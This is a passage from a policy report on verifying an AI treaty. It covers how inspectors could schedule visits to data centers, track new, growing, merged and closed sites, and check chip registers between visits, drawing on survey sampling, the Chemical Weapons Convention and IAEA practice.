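A partial remedy is to group sites on a much smaller scale. The Current Population Survey sorts addresses geographically and groups them into small clusters to cut interviewers' travel, then spreads the chosen clusters across each area. Planners could similarly pair neighboring data centers and spread the pairs across inspection years, but a visit to one site in a pair would warn staff at the other.

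### Permanent random numbers

Dealing sites into panels works well for a list that never changes. If planners dealt the sites again whenever one opened or closed, some sites would get a second visit before others got their first. Statistical offices have the same problem with lists of businesses, and many solve it with permanent random numbers. Each business receives a random number when it joins the list and keeps it for all later selections.

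The Australian Bureau of Statistics has used such a method since 1983. The version below follows the description by McKenzie and Gross, in *Synchronised Sampling*, simplified so that every site leaves after one visit:

1. Give each site a random number between 0 and 1 when it joins the list.
2. Choose a random starting point between 0 and 1.
3. In the first year, select the first n sites at or to the right of the starting point, where n is the visit quota. The year's interval begins at the first of these sites and ends just before the next site on the line.
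4. In each later year, start where the last interval ended and select the next n sites.
5. When the interval reaches 1, continue from 0.

Suppose the numbers drawn for the ten sites are, in ascending order, B 0.08, J 0.12, F 0.19, D 0.35, H 0.55, E 0.58, A 0.62, G 0.66, C 0.91 and I 0.97. The quota is two visits and the starting point is 0.65.

| Year | Interval | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 up to 0.97 | G, C |
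| 2 | 0.97 up to 1, then 0 up to 0.12 | I, B |
| 3 | 0.12 up to 0.35 | J, F |
| 4 | 0.35 up to 0.58 | D, H |
| 5 | 0.58 up to 0.66 | E, A |
| 6 | 0.66 up to 0.97 | G, C |

Suppose a new site, K, joins after the second year's visits and draws the number 0.15. K falls between J and F, so inspectors visit J and K in year three, and F and the sites after it move back one place. If K had drawn 0.70 instead, the interval would already have passed it, and K would wait until year six. When a site closes, it drops out and the next site on the line takes its place. The order of the remaining sites never changes, so inspectors cannot skip a site or visit it twice in one round.

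This version fixes the number of visits each year and lets the length of the cycle vary. An inspectorate could instead move the interval by exactly 0.2 each year. Every site would then come up exactly once every five years, but the number of visits each year would vary. In the small example, the stretch from 0 to 0.2 contains three sites and the stretch from 0.2 to 0.4 contains only one. With 200 sites, a fifth of the line would usually contain between 29 and 51 sites.

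Equally spaced numbers remove most of this variation. *Coordinating the PRN* (Nirel, Reiter and colleagues, 2005) describes a method in which a planner shuffles the N units and gives the first a random number between 0 and 1/N, the second a number between 1/N and 2/N, and so on. Each fifth of the line then holds 40 of the 200 sites. The spacing slowly becomes uneven again as sites close and leave gaps.

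To keep the panels balanced, inspectors can run the method separately for large, medium and small sites, as the Australian statisticians do for groups of businesses. But when a site grows into another size group, the method treats it as leaving one list and joining another, so its record of recent visits is lost. Redefining the groups moves many units at once. When the Australian Bureau of Statistics redesigned its survey of engineering construction in 1999, it wanted to keep as many businesses as possible in the sample, but with this method it could keep at most 501, out of a theoretical maximum of 1,628. Inspectors of data centers would often have to redefine their size groups, so they should also record the date of each site's last visit.

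The Australian method also differs from an inspection schedule in how much of the line it covers. To keep different surveys from burdening the same business, the bureau usually confines each survey to part of the line, at least three times as long as the share of businesses the survey needs. A survey of 10% of businesses might move within 30% of the line and never reach the other 70%. The method guarantees a maximum time in the sample, which protects respondents, but an inspectorate has to move the interval along the whole line to reach every site.

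### How sites that enter and leave affect the selection

A survey's results will be biased unless it includes new units in proportion to their share of the population. *Permanent and Collected Random Number Sampling*, by Ernst, Valliant and Casady, examines whether independent and equally spaced numbers achieve this when the sample size is fixed and the whole sample changes each round, as it does with separate panels. The paper identifies some circumstances in which the sample is approximately proportional, and important cases in which the two methods differ substantially in how they cover new and long-standing units.

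In the ten-site example, starting the interval for year three at J's number, 0.12, creates a bias against new sites because an existing site always takes the first place. A new site that joins after the second year's visits with the number 0.10 falls just before the starting point and has to wait for the next round. New sites lose about 2.5% of their fair share of visits when there are 40 visits a year, and half when there are two. Starting each interval immediately after the last visited site's number, here B's 0.08, removes this particular bias.

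Random numbers can also spread a small group of new sites unevenly. If 10 new sites draw independent numbers, there is an 11% chance that none falls in a given fifth of the line. If a planner spaces the ten equally, each fifth gets two. Nirel and colleagues measured a similar effect in an Israeli survey of manufacturers that adds new firms every two months. Across the sampled groups of firms, the relative variation in the number of new firms selected was about 17% lower with equal spacing. A method that also corrected each selection for earlier surpluses and shortfalls reduced the variation by a further 30%.

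The most recent test comes from Statistics Netherlands, which wants to spread its surveys more evenly among businesses. In *A widely applicable sampling method for spreading the survey burden*, Boonstra and Smeets (2026) simulated a method that works like a queue, where selected units go to the back after each draw and the others move forward. In one simulation, 2% of units entered and 2% left in each of 60 rounds. At a selection rate of 20%, the same as in the illustration, the version with equally spaced numbers selected 19.9% of new units. Average waits between selections also varied less across units. Among units that stayed in one group throughout, the standard deviation of these averages was 0.04 rounds, compared with 1.55 rounds for fresh random draws.

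The queue did less well in a simulation of three surveys, one of which was a rotating panel that replaced a tenth of its members each round. In the largest group of businesses, the number of times a business took part had a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 2.3 under the agency's current method, coordinated across all three surveys. The current method counts how often each business has taken part and selects those with the lowest count first, using random numbers only to break ties. The queue keeps no such count, so a business that has just spent ten rounds in the panel may get no more rest than one that took part once. New businesses still entered the panel at about the intended rate, but some had shorter stays because the queue treats them like members who are already partway through.

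For data centers, this favors a schedule that sorts sites by the date of their last visit and uses random numbers only to choose among sites with equal dates. A new site has no last visit to sort by. Statistics Netherlands solves this problem for business surveys by giving each new business the count of the existing business with the nearest random number, so that new businesses are selected no more often than old ones. Inspectors may well prefer to visit new sites early, even though this makes a year's results less representative.

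### Keeping the numbers hidden

Anyone who knows the random numbers and the starting point can work out the year of every visit in the cycle, so the inspectorate has to keep both secret from the inspected state. Federal law similarly protects the exact locations of the forest inventory's plots, and the US Forest Service shares them only rarely and under specific conditions.

Keeping the order secret protects only the first cycle, and even then the state can rule out each site once inspectors have visited it. By the second cycle the state has seen the whole order, which repeats if the numbers stay the same. To prevent this, inspectors would have to draw new numbers for each cycle and accept the longer gaps between visits, or the extra visits, that reshuffling causes.

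## New, growing, merged and closed sites

Sites open, grow, change hands and close during a rotation. Permanent random numbers or a queue can preserve the order of visits through these changes, but neither determines how long a new site may wait for its first inspection or when a closed one may leave the list. The treaty has to set such rules, because the state decides when to declare each change and could time its declarations to delay visits.

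### New sites

Inspectors could leave new sites until the next cycle, give each one a random place in the current rotation, or make an initial visit within a fixed time. The table compares these rules for a five-year cycle in which sites open at a steady rate and inspectors choose the date of each initial visit at random.

| Rule | Average wait for the first visit | Longest wait | New sites seen within two years |
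|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next cycle | 5 years | Almost 10 years | 8% |
| Random place in the rotation | 2.5 years | 5 years | 40% |
| Initial visit within one year | 6 months | 1 year | 100% |

Holding new sites over until the next plan leaves the current one unchanged, but a state could fill a site with chips, use it for several years and close it before inspectors arrived. Giving each new site a random place in the current rotation keeps each year's results representative, but most new sites would still go uninspected for two years, longer than some of the largest data centers take to build.

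Giving each new site an initial visit seems the best rule. It brings the site's visits forward by two years on average, compared with assigning it a random place in the schedule. Since each site gets one visit every five years, this adds only about 0.4 of a visit per new site. It also gives new sites too much weight in a year's results, but inspectors can correct for this by reporting initial visits separately.

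Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that handles more than a set quantity of Schedule 2 chemicals must receive an initial inspection within one year of first declaring that activity. Inspectors must choose a date that nobody can predict exactly. For Schedule 1 facilities, the convention requires an initial inspection "promptly" after the declaration and sets no number of days.

Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant use this first visit to decide how often to return, based on factors such as production capacity and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. They also draft an access agreement, which the state and the OPCW must normally conclude within 90 days after the inspection. Because the inspection comes first, a state can't delay it by haggling over the agreement's terms. Inspectors could likewise use the first visit to a data center to assign it to a size group and record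 its layout.

The convention set a looser deadline for its first wave of sites. Schedule 2 plants that states declared in its first three years were to have an initial inspection "preferably" within those three years, and the OPCW had to give these inspections priority in its budget. An AI treaty could copy this. For large sites, it should probably set a deadline shorter than one year. Six months seems safer, because a site that doubles its chips every six months would have four times as many by the end of a one-year deadline.

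### What starts the clock

The deadline for an initial visit should run from an event that the state cannot easily postpone. A building permit comes earliest, but inspectors who arrived then would find nothing to count, and some projects never go ahead. The first supply of power is easier to see from outside, because a large data center needs a substation. However, a site may have power well before it has chips. The arrival of the first AI chips matters most for a chip count, but only the operator sees it.

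The best arrangement probably uses two of these events. The operator would declare a planned site when it applied for its first permit, and inspectors would keep planned sites on a separate list. When the first AI chips arrived, inspectors would move the site to the site list and its inspection period would begin that day. If outside evidence showed that the site had been operating earlier, inspectors would count from the earlier date.

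Inspections should begin before a site is complete, because large campuses open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and become fully operational in September 2027. It could not give a completion date for Meta's Hyperion site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts the inspection deadline from the declaration, so a state that declares a Schedule 2 plant late also postpones the inspection. Late declarations are common even under this mature treaty. According to the OPCW (2025), 88 states had submitted declarations of facilities or activities for 2023 by the end of 2024, but only 68 (77%) had met the deadline. If the inspection deadline for a data center runs from the arrival of its chips, a late declaration no longer postpones it, but inspectors may have only weeks to arrange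 the visit.

Nuclear safeguards show why the first declaration should come before construction. Under the IAEA's original rule, called Code 3.1, a state normally had to submit the design of a new facility at least 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material. By then the building could be nearly finished. The modified version of the rule, in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), asks for information much earlier:

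- preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build the facility or authorizes its construction
- a completed questionnaire on the design at least 180 days before construction starts
- a new questionnaire on the facility as built at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives

Only the first of these deadlines suits data centers without changes. xAI planned to take its Colossus 2 site from the start of construction to one gigawatt in 12 months. Each 180-day period could add months to a project like that, so the later deadlines would have to shrink to weeks.

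Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021, so the IAEA has received no early design information on the new reactors Iran has publicly announced. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

Iran also had an initial visit that never took place. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. A bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear facilities began on the day of the planned inspection, and 17 months later inspectors had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was. No deadline could have made a visit possible during the bombing,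 but a treaty could require declarations to include exact coordinates. It could also require every missed initial visit to be referred to the governing body after a fixed time, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Visits during construction

Counting declared chips cannot reveal a room that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a facility against its declared design, including during construction. At a data center, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could house undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses the same risk and also suggests simple video and audio equipment, which could detect undeclared construction.

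Baker and colleagues class these design checks among 15 supplementary measures, each of which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. An operator could add a room after the inspectors' last construction visit, and the checks come too late for existing buildings. Satellite images can't make up for these limits. According to Iran International, the research institute CSIS cautioned in an analysis of an underground site in Iran that such images could not reliably establish the site's depth or internal design.

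An unfinished building contains no model weights or user data, so the host has less to protect during a construction visit. But each construction visit counts against the quota, in addition to the initial visit, so it would make sense to reserve these visits for the largest new sites.

### Growing sites

Suppose inspectors visit a campus with 50,000 chips, and eighteen months later it has 400,000. The site still counts as inspected, but at most one-eighth of its chips were there during the visit. Under a five-year cycle, inspectors might not see the rest for another three and a half years.

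Real campuses grow almost this fast. From a satellite image taken on September 26, 2025, Epoch AI judged that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational. It estimates each building's total power at about 147 megawatts. Epoch AI now estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 824 megawatts, or roughly 1,000 to 1,200 with cooling and other overhead. This is around three and a half to four times the total for the first two buildings, reached in a little over a year.

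A growth trigger deals with this by requiring a revisit whenever a site has grown by a set proportion since the last visit. For the campus with 50,000 chips, two possible triggers compare as follows:

| Trigger | Chip counts at which inspectors return | Visits in 18 months | Smallest share of present chips that were there at the last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling | 100,000; 200,000; 400,000 | 3 | One-half |
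| Each 50% rise | 75,000; 112,500; 169,000; 253,000; 380,000 | 5 | Two-thirds |

If all 10 large sites in the 200-site illustration grew at this rate, revisiting each one every time it doubled would take 20 of the 40 visits a year, and revisiting at each 50% rise would take about 33. Ten of these revisits could replace the yearly visits to large sites, but the rest would replace visits to small ones.

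These figures assume inspectors arrive on the day the site reaches the trigger. If they take three months, a site that doubles every six months grows another 41% in the meantime. The smallest share in the last column then falls to 35% for doublings and 47% for 50% rises. Visiting promptly at each doubling is therefore slightly better than visiting three months late at each 50% rise.

The doubling rule also fits better with the limits that hosts are likely to demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows at most two routine inspections per calendar year at a Schedule 2 plant. In the first 12 months of the example, inspectors would need two visits under the doubling rule and three under the other rule. On balance, the doubling rule looks better, provided that inspectors can come quickly.

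Inspectors need advance notice of an expansion to come quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 180 days' notice of planned changes at Schedule 1 facilities, and the IAEA's modified Code 3.1 requires states to report a significant change as soon as they decide on it. Draft nuclear safeguards rules from the UK government (2026) come closest to a growth trigger. Under them, a facility whose design capacity or maximum inventory changes can become a "repurposed facility", and its operator must declare the design again. Data center operators could similarly report each planned expansion when they order the chips.

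Some operators may expand without notice. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA inspected Iran's Fordow enrichment plant more often and more intensively after Iran made an undeclared change there. Iran's nuclear agency called the IAEA's report incorrect. A treaty could set such a response in advance, for example by halving the maximum gap between inspections for any site where inspectors find far more chips than the state has declared.

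A proportional trigger works badly for very small and very large sites. A site that grows from 1,000 chips to 2,000 hardly needs a special visit, so the rule should also require a minimum increase, perhaps 5,000 chips. Colossus 2 could add computing power equal to 700,000 H100 chips while growing by less than 50%. A second trigger, based on the number of chips added, would cover this, but it would also mean very frequent visits to the few largest campuses, where a permanent presence might be simpler.

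### Merged, split, renamed and re-let sites

A rotation relies on the date of each site's last visit, and a state could try to erase that date by giving the site a new identity. Suppose inspectors last visited a site four and a half years ago and are due back within six months. The owner sells it, and the state declares it as a new site under another name. If new sites get a random place in the rotation, this one could wait up to five more years, leaving up to nine and a half years between visits.

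A deadline for initial visits removes this incentive, because a site declared as new is due for inspection soon. But it also gives an operator with a new building a reason to declare it part of a neighboring site that inspectors visited last month, and so avoid the initial visit. Neither tactic works if a successor always inherits the older last-visit date and a building that inspectors have never visited keeps its own deadline for an initial visit.

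| Change | Last-visit date of the successor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New name, owner or tenant | Unchanged | None |
| Two sites merge | The older of the two dates | The more recently visited part gets an early visit. |
| One site splits | Each part takes the date of the original site. | Each additional part needs its own visit in every cycle. |
| Chips move to a new building elsewhere | None; the building is a new site. | An initial visit |

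Suppose inspectors visited site A in 2027 and site B in 2031, and the two sites merge later in 2031. If the merged site kept B's inspection date, its next visit would be due in 2036, nine years after inspectors last checked A's chips. If it kept A's date, the visit would be due in 2032.

These rules work only if a site's identity depends on its location. Epoch AI's definition depends partly on ownership, so selling half a campus could turn one site into two even if no chips moved. Chemical inspectors use a more stable definition. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies that fill in declarations, defines a site as a "local integration" of one or more plants. The form in *Declaration of “Other Chemical Production Facilities”* (2013) has separate fields for the site's code, name, owner, address and coordinates. When a plant changes hands, the owner's name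 can change while the code and coordinates stay the same.

States also have a reason to merge sites on paper, because one large site gets fewer visits than several small ones. Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb suits a public database but could give inspectors too much ground to cover. A treaty could define a site as no more than a single team can inspect in one visit.

A new tenant can change how a site is used even if every chip stays in place. The tenant's identity is often secret, so inspectors may not learn of the change unless the operator has to report it. The change doesn't require an extra visit to count chips, but the tenant may want new terms of access to protect its own secrets. The old terms should stay in force until the new ones are agreed, so that negotiations don't postpone an inspection.

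### Closed sites

Suppose a site is due for a visit by March, and in February the state reports that it has closed. If inspectors then drop the site from their schedule, nobody checks where the chips went. Closing sites just before their inspections would then be one of the easiest ways to divert chips.

To prevent this, inspectors need to make a closing visit before the chips leave, because afterward the halls will be empty. They would check a sample of the chips against the register and record where the operator plans to send each batch. Later they would confirm that chips with the same serial numbers had reached another declared site, or watch the chips being destroyed. If the chips go to a site that is already due for a growth visit, inspectors can check them then.

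The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for closing chemical weapons factories. The state submits a plan at least 180 days before destruction starts, and inspectors watch the work. Once everything on the declared inventory is gone, the inspectorate confirms this and ends its regular inspections. The state declares the factory destroyed only after that. Data centers could follow the same order, so that a site the state had reported closed would stay on the list until inspectors confirmed the closure.

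The comparison has limits, since working AI chips are legal and valuable and most of them would move to another site. An emptied data center may also keep its power supply and cooling, so an operator could fill it again. Weapons factories that states convert to peaceful use pose a similar risk, and inspectors keep a right of access to them for 10 years under the convention. A shorter period would probably be enough for data centers.

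A site can also leave the list by shrinking below the size at which the state must declare it. Under the convention, a Schedule 2 plant remains declarable if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, or if its operator expects to exceed it in the next. The same rule for data centers would prevent a state from taking one off the list by emptying it for a few months around an expected visit, although inspectors would sometimes visit half-empty buildings as a result.

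If four of the 200 sites in the illustration closed each year, closing visits would take a tenth of the quota. Cameras could make some of these visits unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart propose that everything entering or leaving a data center pass through entrances and exits that the host and the inspectors monitor together, and they expect existing fences and cameras to be enough for this. Inspectors would then have a record of departing chips but would still have to check that the chips arrived somewhere else.

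### Checking the list from outside

All these rules depend on declarations, so inspectors need a way to notice sites that a state declares late or not at all. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much an outsider can find from satellite images. Free Sentinel-2 images reveal when builders clear land and put on roofs. Sharper commercial images show cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI at first knew only the county where some Amazon data centers in Mississippi were located. It found a large area of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana it had already identified.

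Permits also provide dates and sizes. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each.

An inspectorate could keep its own list of likely sites, recording when land was cleared and when roofs and cooling equipment appeared, and compare it with the declared list every few months. If cooling equipment had been in place for three months and the state had declared no chips, the inspectorate would ask why. The delay may be innocent, since construction plans often slip. Microsoft, for instance, paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

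This method works best for large sites in countries that publish permits. Epoch AI misses many smaller sites, and local governments differ in which permits they put online. Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data center of this kind can hold tens of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could also hide a site by building it underground or underwater.

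Estimates of size are also rough. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of power for computing equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error that large could easily hide a 50% rise or falsely suggest one, but it would less often hide a doubling. Comparing two images of the same site is probably more accurate, because inspectors can count the new cooling units. But this would measure cooling capacity, and the chips might arrive months later.

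Outside evidence is most useful as a reason to request a visit. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran did not grant it, and in June the IAEA still could not say how much enriched uranium the country had or where it was.

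## Chip replacement and checks between visits

Inspectors can visit every site on schedule and still miss many chips, because buildings outlast the hardware inside them. If an operator installs a chip after one visit and removes it before the next, no inspector will see it.

How often this happens depends on how long chips stay and how far apart the visits are. Suppose a chip stays for L years at a site that inspectors visit every C years, and its arrival date has nothing to do with the inspection calendar. If L is less than C:

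Chance that a visit falls within the chip's stay = L/C

If the chip stays C years or longer, a visit is certain. If inspectors instead come at random times, once every C years on average, the formula is:

Chance that a visit falls within the chip's stay = 1 − e^(−L/C)

For a chip that stays four years and visits that average five years apart, the two formulas give 80% and 55%. A rotation that reshuffles the sites each cycle falls in between, at 71%, because some gaps between visits are much longer than five years.

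| Years the chip stays | Same order in every cycle | New order in each cycle | Visits at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 55% |
| 5 | 100% | 83% | 63% |
| 6 | 100% | 91% | 70% |

Moving a chip lowers the chance further. If it spends two years at each of two sites with unrelated visit dates, the chance falls from 80% to 64%, because inspectors may come to both sites while the chip is there, or to neither. To guarantee that every chip with a four-year stay is present for a visit, the gap between visits to a site must never exceed four years. In the 200-site illustration, that takes 50 visits a year if inspectors keep to the same order and dates.

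Even when a chip is present, inspectors will probably not check it, since they look at only a sample. If they check a tenth of the chips at each visit, they have about an 8% chance of ever reading the serial number of a chip that stays four years. A small sample can still reveal a large loss. If 10% of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however large the site. If 1% are missing, the sample must include 299 chips to give the same chance. But a sample drawn from the current register cannot include a chip that arrived and left between visits.

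### How long chips stay in use

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exactly how long is controversial, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

A related quantity, how long developers keep using a chip design for their most advanced models, is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. This supports the four-year example only loosely, because an operator may buy a chip long after its release and may keep it for other work after frontier training has moved to newer designs.

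Breakdowns cause very little of the turnover. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, only about 2% of chips would fail in five years. Most chips therefore leave a site because the owner wants newer ones or has another use for them, so a state can influence how long they stay.

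Inspectors could also use the failure rate to check declarations. A site with 50,000 chips should report about 225 failures a year. If it reported 2,500, inspectors would want to see the broken chips, since calling a working chip broken is an easy way to get it off the register. But the failure rate comes from a single supercomputing center, so inspectors would need data from large commercial sites before treating any particular rate as suspicious.

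### What growth does to an old visit

At present, growth in computing capacity makes findings from an old visit out of date faster than chip replacement does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The growth rate of the total stock will approach that of new sales if the trend continues. Epoch AI also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

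If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the capacity that existed a year ago equals 40% of today's, so at least 60% of today's capacity is too new for any inspector to have seen a year ago. That share would be 70% at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI earlier estimated for the period since 2022, and two-thirds at the threefold growth it estimates for the world's stock in 2025. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant and notes that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations.

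For a site that grows g-fold a year and had its last visit t years ago, the share of capacity that inspectors have never had a chance to see is 1 − g^(−t). With g at 2.5, this gives:

| Time since the last visit | Capacity installed since then |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 2 years | 84% |
| 3 years | 94% |
| 5 years | 99% |

Suppose all 200 sites in the illustration grew at this rate. After one full five-year cycle, inspectors would have visited every site, but only about 22% of the state's computing capacity would have been in place when they last visited its site. Visiting every site once a year would raise this share to about 65%. The real shares would be higher if some of the growth took place at new sites, which get an initial visit, or triggered revisits.

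The problem is smaller when measured in chips instead of computing power, because each new generation of chips is more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors should report coverage by both number of chips and computing power, since a state that wanted to divert computing power would probably take the newest chips.

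Even if the total number of chips stopped growing, replacing each chip after four years would leave a quarter of them less than a year old at any time.

### The paper trail for a refresh

When an operator replaces a site's chips, thousands of working chips leave the building for legitimate reasons, so a replacement is a convenient time to divert some of them. Inspectors will seldom be present, so they have to rely on records they can check later.

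*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed rules for such records. Each state would give the treaty's technical body a register of its chips, listing their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer. In an emergency, the state could move chips first and report afterward. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission.

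Counting broken chips as working ones removes the incentive to report false breakdowns, but a 14-day wait for every failed chip makes little sense. A site with 50,000 chips would have about four failures a week at the rate Avellar and Grunewald cite. The operator could put failed chips in a sealed store at the site, report them in the next update, and have inspectors witness the destruction of a whole batch at once. If inspectors didn't visit for five years, the store would hold more than 1,100 chips, so sites with long gaps between visits would need another way to get their batches certified.

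A record of each refresh would then have four parts:

1. The operator lists the serial numbers of the new chips, and the supplier separately reports what it shipped.
2. The operator lists the serial numbers of the chips it removes and the destination of each batch.
3. The receiving site adds the same serial numbers to its own register, or inspectors certify the destruction of the chips.
4. At the next visit, inspectors compare these records with the chips they find.

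Inspectors compare the number of chips at a site with the number at the last visit, adjusted for recorded arrivals and departures. Suppose a site had 10,000 chips at the last visit. Since then it has received 7,000, sent 4,500 to other declared sites, sold 400 and had 100 destroyed. It should now have 12,000. If inspectors find 12,000, the count matches the records, but they still don't know whether the 4,500 chips reached the other sites. As with a closed site, they need to trace the departed chips, which they can do by drawing a second sample from the serial numbers that have left. This sample can include chips that both arrived and left since the last visit, which a count at the original site would miss.

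The state writes most of these records itself, so they are most useful when someone else also holds a copy. If the sending and receiving sites are both in the same state, it can falsify both registers consistently. It has much less control over a foreign chipmaker's records. The draft treaty would have inspectors follow new chips from the factory until an operator installs them at a declared site, which would give inspectors an independent list of arrivals. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a similar directory of chip owners that stays up to date when owners resell or damage their chips. While chips are still in production, the most recent holder is responsible for any that go missing. The same rule would suit retired chips because it gives the seller a reason to make sure the buyer registers them.

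American export rules already require something like this from a few companies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centers in the Data Center Validated End User program, which authorizes certain operators to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Ordinary buyers do not have to keep such logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's records on them show how many chips they have bought over time, not how many are at a site today.

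Even with a good register, inspectors could lose track of old chips sold in small lots. The draft treaty allows groups of chips to stay outside declared sites if their combined computing power is no more than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An operator could sell 50,000 retired H100s in 3,125 lots of 16. The draft forbids owners to recombine these lots, but it requires states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, not to register each one. A treaty could close this gap by requiring that a chip, once registered, stay on the register until it is destroyed, even if its new owner has only a few.

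### Checks that work between visits

Inspectors can use several kinds of check to learn about a site between visits. Avellar and Grunewald assess most of them for export controls, where the main worry is that chips will cross a border. Under a treaty, a state might instead move chips to an undeclared building in the next town, which changes which checks are useful.

Random return requests need the least equipment. Inspectors draw serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an office. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, this is an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or doesn't arrive, an investigation or on-site inspection follows. Inspectors don't have to travel, and the host doesn't have to escort them. The disruption is small, especially if inspectors lend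 the owner a replacement. If a tenth of the registered chips in the illustration's state were missing, each quarterly request for 30 chips would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

A return request shows that the owner can produce the chip within two days, but not that the chip was at its declared site. The deadline is hard to meet if the chip is in another country, but staff at a hidden data center an hour away could remove the chip and mail it in time. This would interrupt work at the hidden site, and a larger request would interrupt it more, but the state would usually pass the test. The receiving office also needs secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a serial number moved from another chip.

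Remote video ties a chip more closely to a particular room. Inspectors can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera around the site. In a directed walkthrough, they name a rack and have the employee open it and read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Walkthroughs suit sites where the host will not accept permanent cameras, and they would let inspectors look at a site again within days of a visit.

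The main weakness is that software can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend several defenses:

- an encrypted connection that the inspectors control
- cameras that prove their identity with a cryptographic certificate
- unscripted requests, such as holding up a code that the inspector has just read out
- fixed cameras placed so that each one is in view of another
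- laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a forger would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once

They still rate video below a physical visit. A video walkthrough could also show a genuine room in the wrong building, so inspectors would need photographs from an earlier visit for comparison. A site that inspectors have never visited is therefore a poor candidate for video.

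Delay-based location checks use the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server, whose location is known, sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 300 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia says it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. At that price, inspectors could check every connected chip every day, far more than any other method allows.

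The precision is too low to distinguish one building from another nearby. A hidden site 20 kilometers from the declared one changes the delay by about 0.13 milliseconds at most, and ordinary network equipment can easily obscure a difference that small. Chips in storage or transit do not reply at all. A state could also route messages over unusually fast cables to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of one of the servers. The most serious risk is that someone steals the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys against the most capable governments.

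Seals and cameras keep the results of a visit useful for months afterward. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A broken seal shows the next inspector that someone has opened a door or cabinet, though a seal can't prevent this. Seals work well for chips that nobody needs to touch, such as spares and retired chips awaiting resale or destruction, but badly for racks in daily use. At a site of 50,000 chips with four failures a week, staff would break seals several times a week to make repairs, and inspectors could not tell a repair from a theft. Cameras at the exits suit a working hall better, because they record only what leaves and not the repairs inside.

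The table compares how the checks handle three situations, assuming the inspectors pick the chip in question and their equipment works.

| Check | Chip moved abroad | Chip moved to a hidden building nearby | Chip switched off at its declared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return request | Probably detected, because the deadline is short | Probably missed | Confirmed as present |
| Directed video walkthrough | Detected | Detected | Confirmed as present |
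| Delay-based check | Detected | Usually missed | No reply, so a false alarm is possible |
| Cameras at the exits | Removal recorded | Removal recorded | No removal recorded |

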